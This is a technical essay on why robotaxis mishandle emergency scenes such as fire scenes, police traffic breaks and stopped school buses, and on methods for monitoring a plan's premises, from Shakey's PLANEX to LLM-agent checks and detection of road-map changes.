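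Unlike the stationary cars that blocked the way on Nueces Street and at Guadalupe, a Waymo in Austin had caused harm by moving in October 2025. Holmes said it entered a fire scene, backed over a hose line and remained stuck after the line filled with pressurized water. Measuring the hose's height accurately would not have been enough, because a hose that is flat when the car reaches it can become a barrier a minute later. The software would have had to infer what the hose was for from the fire engine and the crew.

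Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 reports about automated vehicles by late April 2026. The reports cover near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions, and the city does not independently verify them, so the total is weak evidence of how often cars fail at emergency scenes. Incidents in which responders had to take control are better evidence, because an officer has to be there. The Next Web reported that TechCrunch had found at least six such incidents involving Waymo through March.

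### Smoke on June 20

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on a Zoox recall, gives the clearest account of a car that did not detect an emergency scene in time. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where crews had not yet put out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee. Responders then placed cones across two of the three through lanes.

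The hard braking suggests that the software didn't detect the need to stop until the car was very close and only an emergency maneuver was left. The smoke hid the engines and the crew, but it was also a cue. A human driver who can't see through smoke slows down without knowing what is behind it, because the premise that the road ahead is visible has expired. Zoox likewise described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

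The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox counted this as the only event of its kind. As an interim measure, the company strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on July 15 it released software with better smoke detection. The procedures depend on somebody knowing about the fire, and the software depends on the car detecting the smoke, so each covers some cases the other would miss.

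### The traffic break on I-280

On November 6, 2026, four months after the letter, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back northbound traffic on Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard while a crew cleared debris. In this routine maneuver, called a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them. It needs no cones or signs, and the empty freeway beyond the patrol cars looks like an open road.

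Brian Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* draws on video and the Highway Patrol's account to describe a Waymo that tried to get around stopped traffic. The car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the event, so blocking the gap was the only way they could change the car's behavior. The attempt was one of the two grounds for California's freeway order.

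Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a car that could not recognize a police blockade. The car clearly detected the patrol cars as objects, since it steered for the gap between them and did not hit the one that moved across. The video cannot show whether the software also classified them as police vehicles on duty. Even if it did, it still needed to infer from their position that nobody could pass.

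Every human driver in the front row had also stopped and left an open gap unused, a cue that required no knowledge of policing. People rarely do that on a freeway without a reason, so software that treated it as evidence of a rule it had not detected would have had grounds to wait. The cue can mislead, though, because drivers also stop in a row behind a broken-down truck, where going around is correct.

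### The school-bus recall

In each of these emergencies, a car failed to respond properly when the usual rules no longer applied. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 concerns the opposite error, in which a car correctly began to wait but drove on while the reason for waiting was still there.

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must generally stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed its robotaxis' early departures to the combination of two parts of its software.

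One part of the software was a set of features meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the software determines that a car is in such a vehicle's way, it treats that as a reason for the car to move. These features had been present for some time without causing the problem. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do. After a release dated August 20, 2025, changed the prediction method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and that the car should therefore proceed.

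Waymo did not publish the details of the new method. For illustration, suppose the old method predicted that a stopped school bus would stay where it was, while the new one more often predicted that it would pull out. The waiting car would then appear to be blocking the bus. It could move off even if the bus's lights and stop arm had not changed and the cameras were detecting both correctly.

The engineers also relied on a premise that expired. The features for clearing the way were safe around school buses as long as the prediction software seldom reported a waiting car as an obstruction. That was true until August 20, when a change to a different component made it false. Someone who tested only the unchanged features against the old predictions would have found nothing wrong.

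Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and went on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company connected it to this behavior only later. In October, engineers found the cause while analyzing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the fix reached all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On December 2 the Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 copies of the fifth-generation ADS. Waymo linked the behavior to 12 traffic citations, all from September 25 to November 14, and to no collisions.

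The bus's flashing lights and stop arm mark when the duty to wait begins and ends, so the cars had direct evidence of whether they still had to wait. The software let an indirect estimate of what the bus driver wanted override that evidence. Waymo's wording suggests that the software still represented the duty but ranked it below another goal. In effect, the cars treated the duty as expired while the flashing lights showed that it still applied.

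According to Waymo, the remedy stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. This is more reliable than correcting the prediction alone, because the rule holds even if a later release makes the predictions wrong again. The rule is also narrow, so the cars can still clear the way elsewhere, as Morrison's letter demanded that driverless cars do for emergency vehicles. If Waymo had lowered the priority of clearing the way everywhere, its cars might have waited properly for school buses but blocked more ambulances.

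The fix did not end the passings in Austin. The school district had documented 19 by the time of a letter in November. This led Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had an appropriate software fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 passings are not among them and may have had other causes. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets since August, and Travis Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune that violations had continued after the district raised the matter with Waymo. One passing in January followed a remote assistant's mistaken advice, so the continued violations alone don't show that the fix failed.

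Pickford said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning." A ticket goes to the company, and the cars' behavior doesn't change until engineers find the cause and release new software. The release came eight weeks after the first known event.

### Perception or the ranking of goals

There are two competing explanations for cases like these. One is that the cars fail to perceive the scene and need to get better at recognizing smoke, flares, officers and stop arms. The other is that they perceive it well enough but wrongly prioritize making progress or obeying a traffic signal over yielding to an officer.

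Zoox's case supports the perception account, because the reaction was late and the remedy targeted detection. The school-bus recall counts against it as a general explanation, because Waymo's cars had responded to the bus before they drove on, and the remedy changed which goal came first. But the ranking of goals does not fully explain the school-bus case either, since the same features had not caused this behavior before the August release. The error required both the poor ranking and a false belief about impeding another vehicle, so fixing either could have prevented it.

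Neither poor perception nor wrongly ranked priorities explains the traffic break and the ignored hand signals well. The car on I-280 detected and avoided vehicles, and Waymo seems unlikely to have ranked a faster trip above a known police order. More likely, the software detected the relevant objects but did not infer the rule they implied. This is a partial update, like detecting cones without concluding that the lane is closed. A sharper camera wouldn't supply the missing inference, and a new ranking would have no effect until the software had concluded that there was an order to obey.

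A test on a closed track could separate these explanations. An officer signals a car to stop at an intersection with no traffic light, then gives the same signal from the same spot against a green light. If the car stops only when there is no light, it recognizes the gesture but gives the light priority over the officer. If it ignores the officer both times, the engineers should check the logs to see whether the software detected a person, identified an officer and recognized the gesture as an order to stop. Repeating both trials with a wave to proceed, once without a light and once against a red one, would test the failure at Sixth and Guadalupe, where the cars stayed when people were telling them to go.

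## Writing down a plan's premises and monitoring them

A car can check whether a ramp is still open only if its software represents "the ramp is open" as something the plan needs. In the oldest form of execution monitoring, the planner lists in advance what each step depends on, and a second program checks the list while the plan runs. Researchers at SRI in California first did this with a wheeled robot called Shakey, which they worked on from 1966 to 1972 (the dates are from *Shakey the Robot*).

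### Shakey's triangle table

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, described each action by its preconditions and by the statements it makes true or false. For example, to push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must lead to the next room. A program called PLANEX then supervised the plan's execution. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*) stored the plan for PLANEX as a *triangle table*, which shows where each fact comes from and which step needs it.

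The table below does this for the freeway part of the airport trip. It includes only facts that a later step or the goal needs.

| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 | Made true by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: take ramp | Car at ramp; ramp open | | | |
| Step 2: keep lane | Lane open | Car on freeway | | |
| Step 3: leave at exit | Exit open | | Car at exit | |
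| Goal | Passenger aboard | | | Car on airport road |

The facts that the rest of the plan needs at any point form a rectangle in the table, which Fikes and colleagues call a *kernel*. Before step 2, for example, the kernel consists of the rows from step 2 down and the first two columns of facts. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, calculated the same sets by working backward from the goal:

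$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is what step $i$ needs, $A_i$ is what it makes true, and $K_{i+1}$ is what must hold once it is finished. For the airport trip, this gives:

- **before step 3:** car at exit, exit open, passenger aboard;
- **before step 2:** car on freeway, lane open, exit open, passenger aboard;
- **before step 1:** car at ramp, ramp open, lane open, exit open, passenger aboard.

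"Ramp open" appears only in the set for step 1. If a crew closes the ramp before the car gets there, the plan no longer works. If the crew closes it after the car has passed, the car can ignore the report, as the truck could once it had crossed its bridge.

"Exit open" is in all three sets, so a closed exit matters while the car is still on a city street and can easily detour. A program that checked only the next step's preconditions would let the car enter the freeway before detecting the closure. However, the table doesn't account for temporary problems. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a stretch of road that the driver won't reach for hours.

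PLANEX tests the sets from the bottom of the table up. If the goal row holds, it stops. Otherwise it runs the latest step whose set holds, so it can skip steps. If a detour has brought the car onto the freeway by another ramp, the set for step 2 holds, so PLANEX does not send the car back to the first ramp. If a step fails but its set still holds, PLANEX repeats the step. If no set holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

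In Fikes' worked example, a robot has to push three boxes together. Two of them already touch, which the robot finds, so PLANEX skips that push. The third box is in another room, and the robot's world model wrongly lists the door between the rooms as open. PLANEX therefore sends the robot to the door, where the robot detects that it is shut. PLANEX then gets a new plan that goes through two other doors.

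PLANEX tests its statements against the world model, so it can detect an expired premise only after something else has corrected the model. A later planner, SIPE, had the same limit. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* assumes that new information arrives as logical statements and leaves aside the difficult problem of getting them from sensors. That is the important problem for a car that drives between traffic cones because its software still represents the lane as open, since the premise "lane open" would pass a check against the software's model.

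### Causal links

A triangle table puts the steps in a fixed order, whereas a *partial-order planner* orders two steps only where the order matters. Suppose a robotaxi must charge its battery and have its cabin cleaned before a pickup. The planner records a *causal link* from charging to the pickup, labeled with the condition "enough battery power," which charging supplies. Another passenger trip between the two would be a *threat* to the link because it would drain the battery. The planner therefore places that trip before the charging. Charging and cleaning can go in either order.

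During execution, each link specifies how long a condition must hold and which step depends on it. If the charger is occupied, the car can go for cleaning first. If the plan fixed charging first, PLANEX would find no set of conditions that held and would request a new plan. The links prevent this false alarm. They also show which steps a failure affects, so the agent can repair that part of the plan and keep the rest.

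*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses causal links with two-armed robots whose movements come from a learned control policy. One robot builds a bridge by placing supports and laying a beam across them. If something knocks a support out of place, the system records that the step of placing it is complete and, separately, that the beam is missing a support. After each action, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) checks camera images to see whether the conditions for later steps still hold. If the evidence is insufficient, the system makes up to three more observations, and it stops if the evidence is still insufficient after those.

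On ten simulated tasks with one disturbance per run, robots with the full system succeeded in 60 percent of runs. Without the check on later steps' conditions they succeeded in 48 percent, and with the learned policy alone in 32 percent. The first two versions ran 100 times each, so chance could account for some of the 12-point gap between them. On real robots, successes rose from 12 to 17 out of 30, without staged disturbances. In the block-building task, an arm sometimes knocked over a block that later steps needed, and the system detected this and put the block back. Plugging in a network cable improved only from two successes to three, because the robot's control usually wasn't precise enough to push the plug all the way in, even though the plan's premises still held.

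### When a better plan appears

A triangle table and a set of causal links cover the plan that the agent chose, but not the options it rejected. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, also monitor the reasons for rejecting those options. Suppose a planner preferred to land a helicopter in Washington but chose Pittsburgh because Washington had fog. Fog in Pittsburgh would make the plan fail, and any good plan monitor would catch that. If the fog in Washington lifts, the plan still works, but the reason for choosing Pittsburgh no longer holds.

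Their system also tracks sets whose members can change. To load every package in Pittsburgh onto a truck, for example, the planner creates one goal for each package it has a record of. When another package arrives, every statement about the earlier packages is still true, so checking those statements would not reveal the new one. A monitor on the set detects the new package, and the planner adds a step for it. Other monitors can lead the planner to cut a step that has become unnecessary or switch to an alternative it had set aside.

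Veloso and colleagues wanted to catch changes during planning, which can take hours or days for a large operation. In one artificial test, they changed the world partway through planning so that a single step would reach the goal. The planner with monitors switched to the short plan and finished sooner, and it saved more time when the change came early. In another test, a condition that the plan needed became permanently false. The planner with monitors moved to an alternative, while the one without them produced a plan that could not work. These small demonstrations left open how the planner should decide whether a change justifies a new plan, and how having many monitors affects the overhead.

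A plan can also stop being the best one without any single condition becoming true or false. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, distinguish a valid plan, which will reach the goal, from an optimal one, which no other valid plan beats. In their example, an agent can buy goods at either of two markets. Suppose the round trip to the first costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the round trip to the second costs 30 and each item costs 3. For eight items, the first market is cheaper, at 50 against 54. If the order grows to twelve, the second is cheaper, at 66 against 70, even though both markets are still open and their prices haven't changed.

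Fritz and McIlraith's planner stores a cost formula for the current plan and for each alternative left over from its search. When something changes, the planner recalculates only the formulas that depend on it. If the planner then keeps the current plan, that plan is still optimal, provided that the world model and the current facts are right. But the test is conservative, so it sometimes triggers unnecessary replanning.

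They tested it on 2,574 simulated changes to shopping problems. It confirmed the plan as optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, though the old plan was still optimal in 340 of those. In the remaining 344, the old plan still worked but a better one existed, and a monitor that checked only validity would have missed all of these cases. The proportions depend on which changes the experimenters chose, so they would differ on a road network. On average, the check was 209 times faster than planning again from scratch.

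For a robotaxi, monitoring whether the plan still works is more urgent than monitoring whether it is still the best one, because missing a closed lane can kill someone, while missing a better route usually adds a few minutes to the trip. Monitoring for a better plan does matter when a safe detour is about to disappear.

### The qualification problem

All these methods check conditions that a person or program has written down. John McCarthy pointed out that an ordinary action depends on more conditions than anyone can list, which he called the *qualification problem*. In the standard example, a potato in the tailpipe stops a car from starting. Sensible drivers don't check for one, and someone could put one there after a check.

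The robotaxi cases include several conditions of this kind. A designer who listed "ramp open" and "lane open" might not have thought to add that the pavement has set, or that the hose in the road will not fill with water while the car is on top of it. Engineers can add each condition after an accident, but the list will never be complete, and every addition creates another check that can raise a false alarm.

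McCarthy's own answer was to let a reasoner assume that nothing prevents an action unless the stated facts imply otherwise. In his example, copied on the documentation site of the logic-programming system SWI-Prolog, a traveler plans to fly from Glasgow to Moscow via London. The formal system infers that the plan will work. When someone adds the fact that the traveler has lost the ticket in London, that conclusion no longer follows, and the system infers that buying another ticket and flying on will work. This lets an agent act without first ruling out every possible obstacle, but the traveler still has to notice that the ticket is gone.

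### Noticing without a complete list

An agent can check whether an action had its expected effect without listing everything that could have prevented it. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a planning system that runs a test after each action and replans if the action failed. Similarly, a driver whose engine does not start can notice the problem without having considered that a potato might be blocking the tailpipe. This works well when failure does little harm and the agent can try again. It would not have helped the Cruise car in San Francisco, which was already in the wet concrete when its wheels turned without moving it forward.

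The cars that entered closed freeway lanes are a harder test for this kind of monitor. They were on the freeway, moving at speed and presumably getting closer to their destinations. Every effect expected from the route had occurred, so the monitor would have reported success.

A designer can also write down how the surroundings should behave. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) uses formulas about how conditions change over time to specify the desired behavior of both a system and its environment. For a car, one expectation could be that an open lane will not stay empty for long when nearby lanes are crowded. Cones, a police order or debris could all lead to a violation. The designer still has to think of the expectation, but does not have to list everything that could violate it.

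Other monitors watch for general signs of trouble. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reacts when a coding agent spends seven steps in a row in the same phase of its work. Before any intervention, the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps in runs that solved the problem and 7.61 in runs that did not. Those averages don't show how many successful runs would also trigger the alarm. More importantly, an agent with an expired premise may not struggle. The coding agent that used the old free-shipping threshold gave its wrong answer without apparent difficulty.

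Engineers can also train a monitor to recognize failures. *Guardian* (2025) is a vision-language model that takes a description of a robot's subtask and images from before and after it, and outputs whether the robot succeeded. It can also assess a plan from the starting images. A trained monitor may pick up signs that nobody would have thought to list, but what it detects depends on its training examples. A monitor trained on the ramp signs that Waymo's cars passed in April might still have missed the cones in May. Engineers can generate more examples in simulation, but only of failures they think to simulate.

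These general monitors are most useful for conditions that nobody listed, but none of them replaces the list. A premise such as "ramp open" is easy to write down, and a car can test it before committing to the ramp, whereas an unexpected effect often appears only after the car has committed.

### Plans with no written premises

A language-model agent often writes its plan as a few sentences that omit the conditions the plan depends on. Recent systems have the model write these down. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes translating each step of a plan into preconditions and effects so that a model checker, a program that tests formal descriptions, can look for errors. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), a trained language model records the causal links as it plans, and a symbolic program then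 looks for missing support and threats. Both methods find faults before the plan runs and don't detect later changes, but they produce the statements a monitor would need.

Several robot systems check such statements against camera images. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a system that takes the preconditions of the next action from a formal description and asks a vision-language model about each one. Before the robot picks up a cup, the system asks whether the cup is on the table, whether it is within reach and whether the hand is empty. After the action, it checks the effects in the same way. *PLanAR* (2026) also checks before and after each action and replans on failure. A car at the ramp would not detect that its exit is shut if it checked only the conditions for its next action. Lu and colleagues' system covers that case because it also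 checks the conditions for later steps.

Whether a check can catch an expired premise depends on the evidence it uses. The verifier in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) receives the same image that the planner saw. It can reject a plan to open a drawer that was already open in the image, but it cannot detect that somebody has since shut the drawer. *GAVEL* (2026) tests a plan against a graph of the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, and *ToolGate* (2026) allows a tool call only if its precondition holds in a stored record of the state. Like PLANEX, both will accept an expired premise until something updates the graph or record.

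A related approach limits which facts a plan can use. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents that plan only from what they have observed with agents that fill the gaps with assumptions. Planning only from observations removes guesses, but what an agent has observed can later stop being true.

What triggers the check also matters. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the instructions tell an agent to look up the current state if it is unsure about a condition. An agent that is confident in an outdated belief has no reason to look, and a single invalid action ends the test. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks three ways of imposing a condition by how easily each can fail. Suppose an agent must not ship canceled orders. The weakest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may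 not follow. A stronger one is code that checks the order before every shipment, however confident the model is. The strongest is to give the agent no shipping tool. But even correct code will let a canceled order through if it reads an outdated record.

*Soteria* (2026) attaches a precondition to each tool, but it concerns the tool's inputs, so a well-formed order number could pass even after the customer has canceled the order. *Soteria* also allows rules about the whole sequence of calls, and a designer could use one to require the agent to check the order again before shipping.

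*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes PlanFence, a system that records what a plan depends on without asking the model. Whenever an agent stores a plan, ordinary program code links it to the exact versions of the records that were in the model's context. Before an important action, PlanFence requests the current version of each linked record from its owner. If a record has changed, the agent can replan once, and if the new plan also fails the check, PlanFence blocks the action.

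Checking a plan's premises catches a failure that refreshing the agent's memory does not. In 30 trial runs without such a check, 15 agents had received the revised requirement but still carried out the wrong action from the old plan. Chen and colleagues then staged 30 runs in which a requirement changed after planning. Agents that refreshed their information only after choosing an action followed the outdated plan every time, while PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly. In a further version, an agent that refreshed its information before choosing chose correctly in 28 of the 30 runs but completed none of the tasks, because a second agent with old information reversed the action.

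PlanFence partly avoids the qualification problem because checking that none of the declared records has changed covers everything in them without listing each condition. It does not cover records that the programmers failed to declare, or conditions that no record mentions. A record can also change in the check-to-use gap, as happened in one of the live tests.

Similarly, software that learns to turn camera images into steering may never represent "lane open" as a statement. In the robots of Lu and colleagues, a learned policy produced the movements while a separate layer kept the written plan and checked its conditions. A car could handle the problem with a similar layer for its ramp, lanes and exit. But a car on a freeway cannot safely stop when the checks remain inconclusive, as the robot can at its table.

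## Detecting that the road no longer matches the map

A prior map records many premises, for example that a lane runs here, that a solid line bounds it and that a crosswalk lies ahead. Shakey's PLANEX could test its premises only against a stored model, but a car can test many of the map's premises with its sensors as it drives.

### What the map holds and how often it changes

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) released road maps that record the edges of each lane, the paint on each edge and the outlines of crosswalks. Other maps add traffic lights, signs, speed limits and speed bumps. Driving software uses such a map to keep to legal paths and to plan for road its sensors can't reach yet.

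*ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) sorts changes to a road into five kinds. They are changes to the road's shape (such as widening), its appearance (such as repainted lines), its function (such as a lane reserved for buses), the way its lanes connect (such as an added merge), and the number of lanes. A crew can also close a lane while the layout on the map stays correct, as in the Waymo closures.

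Permanent road changes are rare. Lambert and Hays divided six U.S. cities into squares 30 meters wide and used five months of data from a fleet of driverless cars to count the squares that had a new lane layout or crosswalk. In Pittsburgh, about 7 squares in 1,000 changed, and in Palo Alto fewer than 1 in 1,000. At any moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a changed square. If it crossed one square every 30 meters, it would meet a changed one about every 540 kilometers.

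Those figures leave out temporary closures, which are far more common in cities. Lambert and Hays proposed leaving cones and barriers to object-detection software, and most later research on map changes has covered only paint, curbs and crosswalks. This research therefore mostly doesn't address cases like the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

### Localizing, predicting and comparing

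The car first has to *localize* itself, or find its position on the map. Satellite positioning is accurate only to within a few meters, so the software refines the estimate by aligning lane lines and curbs in the camera images with those on the map.

It then predicts what the sensors should detect from that position. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes this prediction as

$$p(z_t \mid x_t, m)$$

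$p(z_t \mid x_t, m)$ is the probability of the measurement $z_t$ if the car is at position $x_t$ and the map $m$ is correct. For example, the map determines which surface a laser beam should hit first, and so what distance the sensor should report. A very improbable measurement is evidence that the map, the position or the sensor is wrong.

To predict what the car's front camera should see, Lambert and Hays drew the map from the camera's viewpoint. They used laser measurements to leave out anything hidden behind a truck or a building, so that a hidden crosswalk would not count as missing. A neural network then used the drawing and the camera image to classify the scene as changed or unchanged.

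*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the map with the road one element at a time. Its network starts from each line on the old map and checks whether the camera images support it. Supported lines count as matched and the others as outdated, while anything in the images that the map lacks counts as new. This is more useful to a planner than a single judgment about the whole scene, because the planner can check whether its route depends on an outdated line.

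### What a cone and a sign are worth

One mismatch seldom settles the matter, so the software has to combine several pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this. The odds that a lane is closed after some evidence $e$ equal the odds before it, multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{closed} \mid e)}{P(\text{open} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{closed})}{P(\text{open})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{closed})}{P(e \mid \text{open})}$$

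Suppose one lane in a thousand is closed, so the odds that a given lane is closed are 1 to 999. The car then detects a cone. If cones are 20 times as common beside closed lanes as beside open ones, the odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of only about 2 percent. Next the car detects a closure sign, which multiplies the odds by 100. They become 2,000 to 999, or about two to one, and the probability is about two thirds.

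Even with both cues, the lane has a one in three chance of being open, because closures were so rare to begin with. Whether a two-thirds chance of closure is enough to make the car leave the lane depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. On a stretch where crews close one lane in a hundred, the same cone and sign would make a closure about 95 percent likely.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the two cues are independent given whether the lane is closed, and often they aren't. For example, a crew that has reopened the lane but not yet collected its equipment may leave both a cone and a sign on the shoulder. If seeing the sign after the cone multiplies the odds of a closure by only 10, the probability of a closure is 17 percent instead of 67.

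### Thirty frames of one missing line

The same mistake is worse with video. Suppose the map shows a lane line and the camera doesn't detect it. If the paint is gone, the software will report the line missing in every frame. If the paint is still there, assume that wear, shadows and traffic make the software report the line missing in half of all frames. One such frame then doubles the odds that the paint is gone.

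A camera can record thirty frames in a second. If misses in those frames were independent, thirty in a row would multiply the odds that the line has gone by $2^{30}$, or about a billion, raising them from 1 to 999 to about a million to one. But one patch of glare or standing water can hide the line in all thirty frames. If that happens on one pass in ten, thirty misses in a row have a probability of at least one tenth even where the line is intact. They can then multiply the odds by at most 10, so the probability that the line has gone is at most about 1 percent.

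*Principles of Robot Autonomy* similarly notes that treating the laser beams of one scan as independent is convenient and often works, but that neighboring beams that hit the same object are correlated.

More frames from the same second add almost no new evidence. A frame from another angle would help, as would a laser reading of how strongly the road surface reflects, or a second car passing an hour later when the sun has moved. Software that counts each pass as one observation will be slower to declare a change, but its confidence will be more accurate.

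### How localization can hide a change

Suppose a crew repaints every line on a street half a meter farther to the left. The car measures its distance to the lines and looks for the best-fitting position on the old map, which is half a meter to the right of its true position. The software treats the change in the road as an error in its own position and adopts the new one. Every line then matches the map, so the comparison finds nothing wrong.

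If the curbs have stayed where they were, no position fits both the curbs and the lines. The software may then settle on a compromise that replaces a large mismatch at the lines with small mismatches at both, which look like ordinary noise.

One remedy is a second position estimate that doesn't use the map. Lambert and Hays describe an earlier method by Pannen and colleagues that compares two estimates. Both use the car's measured motion, but one adds satellite positioning and the other adds the camera's detections of lanes and road edges. A lasting disagreement suggests that the map is wrong, although an error of a few meters in the satellite estimate would hide a shift of half a meter.

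Du and colleagues instead leave outdated lines out of the position calculation. In their tests, this cut the average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 centimeters. Lambert and Hays assumed the car's position was already accurate, so their scores don't include errors that arise in calculating it.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A fleet receives evidence about the same line pass after pass and has to decide when to stop trusting the map. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard test for this. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score $S$, which starts at zero:

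$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log_2 \frac{p_1(z_t)}{p_0(z_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_1(z_t)$ is the probability of the latest observation if the road has changed, and $p_0(z_t)$ is its probability if the road has not. The test signals a change when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose a car fails to detect a line on 10 percent of passes when the line is there and on 80 percent when it is gone. (The other 20 percent could come from traces of old paint.) A pass without the line then adds $\log_2(0.8/0.1) = 3$ to the score, and a pass with it subtracts about 2.2. With a threshold of 9, nine passes might go as follows, if a crew removes the line after the fourth:

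| Pass | Line detected? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | No | 3.0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | No | 3.0 |
| 6 | No | 6.0 |
| 7 | Yes | 3.8 |
| 8 | No | 6.8 |
| 9 | No | 9.8: change declared |

The miss on the second pass fades away, while the misses after the fourth outweigh the one detection among them.

The test responds quickly because the score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, the longer the map had been right, the longer the test would take to detect a change. A hundred passes over an intact line would bring the score to about −165, and after a real change it would take more than eighty passes just to return to zero.

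A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. With base-2 logarithms and a threshold of $h$, the average wait before a false alarm is at least $2^h$ passes, or 512 when $h = 9$. A city has many thousands of lines, so a threshold of 9 would produce frequent false alarms. Raising it to 20 lengthens the average wait to at least a million passes, while the typical delay in detecting a real change only increases from about five passes to about ten.

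CUSUM takes no account of how often roads change. A Bayesian alternative, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed, tracks the odds $O$ of a change and includes the hazard rate $\rho$, here the chance per pass that the line disappears:

$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + \rho}{1 - \rho} \times \frac{p_1(z_t)}{p_0(z_t)}$$

As with the bridge, the hazard rate keeps the system from becoming permanently certain that nothing has changed.

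Both tests assume that observations are independent given the state of the road, so feeding them thirty frames from one second would trigger an alarm almost at once. They also take time, but a car approaching a closed ramp gets one pass and has to decide from the cues it sees before the turn.

### Updating the map for the whole fleet

In Du and colleagues' system, each car sends the map it has built to a server, which combines reports from several cars and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They tested this on 15 groups of recordings from overlapping drives. On straight roads, methods that map from a single drive scored between 37 and 40 out of 100. With the shared map, the score was 45.6 on the second pass and 57.6 on the third.

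Changing the map too readily can also cause errors. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) compares several update rules for a robot over three months. Under one rule, the robot replaced all the landmarks on its map with those in its latest image. If something blocked its view or it had misjudged its position, it put the new landmarks in the wrong places and would then use the faulty map to estimate its next position.

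*PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system at the Chinese map service AutoNavi that covers more than 360 cities and moved map updates from weekly to hourly. Its network takes road and lane shapes from other systems and works out, for example, how roads connect inside an intersection, so the hourly figure doesn't measure how long a change on the street takes to reach the map. Hourly updates also can't help the first car to reach a new closure, and a traffic break may be over before the next update.

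A fleet could require less evidence to warn its cars than to edit the map. If one car detects a possible mismatch, the fleet might send the next car a temporary warning, which is easy to withdraw, but wait until the tenth pass to change the map permanently.

### From simulated changes to real ones

Real map changes are too rare to train on easily, so researchers usually take a correct map, alter it with a program and train a network to detect the mismatch. One of the first things Lambert and Hays tested was whether this works on real streets. Their dataset has 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds, and more than 200 contain real changes. They trained on six types of simulated change, such as a deleted crosswalk or an added bike lane. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on changed scenes and the accuracy on unchanged scenes, so guessing would give 50 percent.

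| What the network received | Simulated changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map, camera image and labeled image | 84% | 72% |
| Map and camera image | 86% | 68% |
| Map only | 84% | 54% |

The labeled image marks which pixels are road, lane line or crosswalk. The network in the bottom row received no information about the road, yet it scored 84 percent on simulated changes because it had learned to recognize an altered map, for example by an asymmetrical crosswalk. It did little better than guessing on real changes.

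The network in the top row detected 67 percent of real changes and raised a false alarm in 22 percent of unchanged scenes. An alarm from it therefore multiplies the odds of a real change by about 3, much less than one cone does in the cones and signs example. If the network checked each map square once, and one square in 18,000 had changed, it would produce about 6,000 false alarms for every change it found. Lambert and Hays concluded that such models were not yet accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

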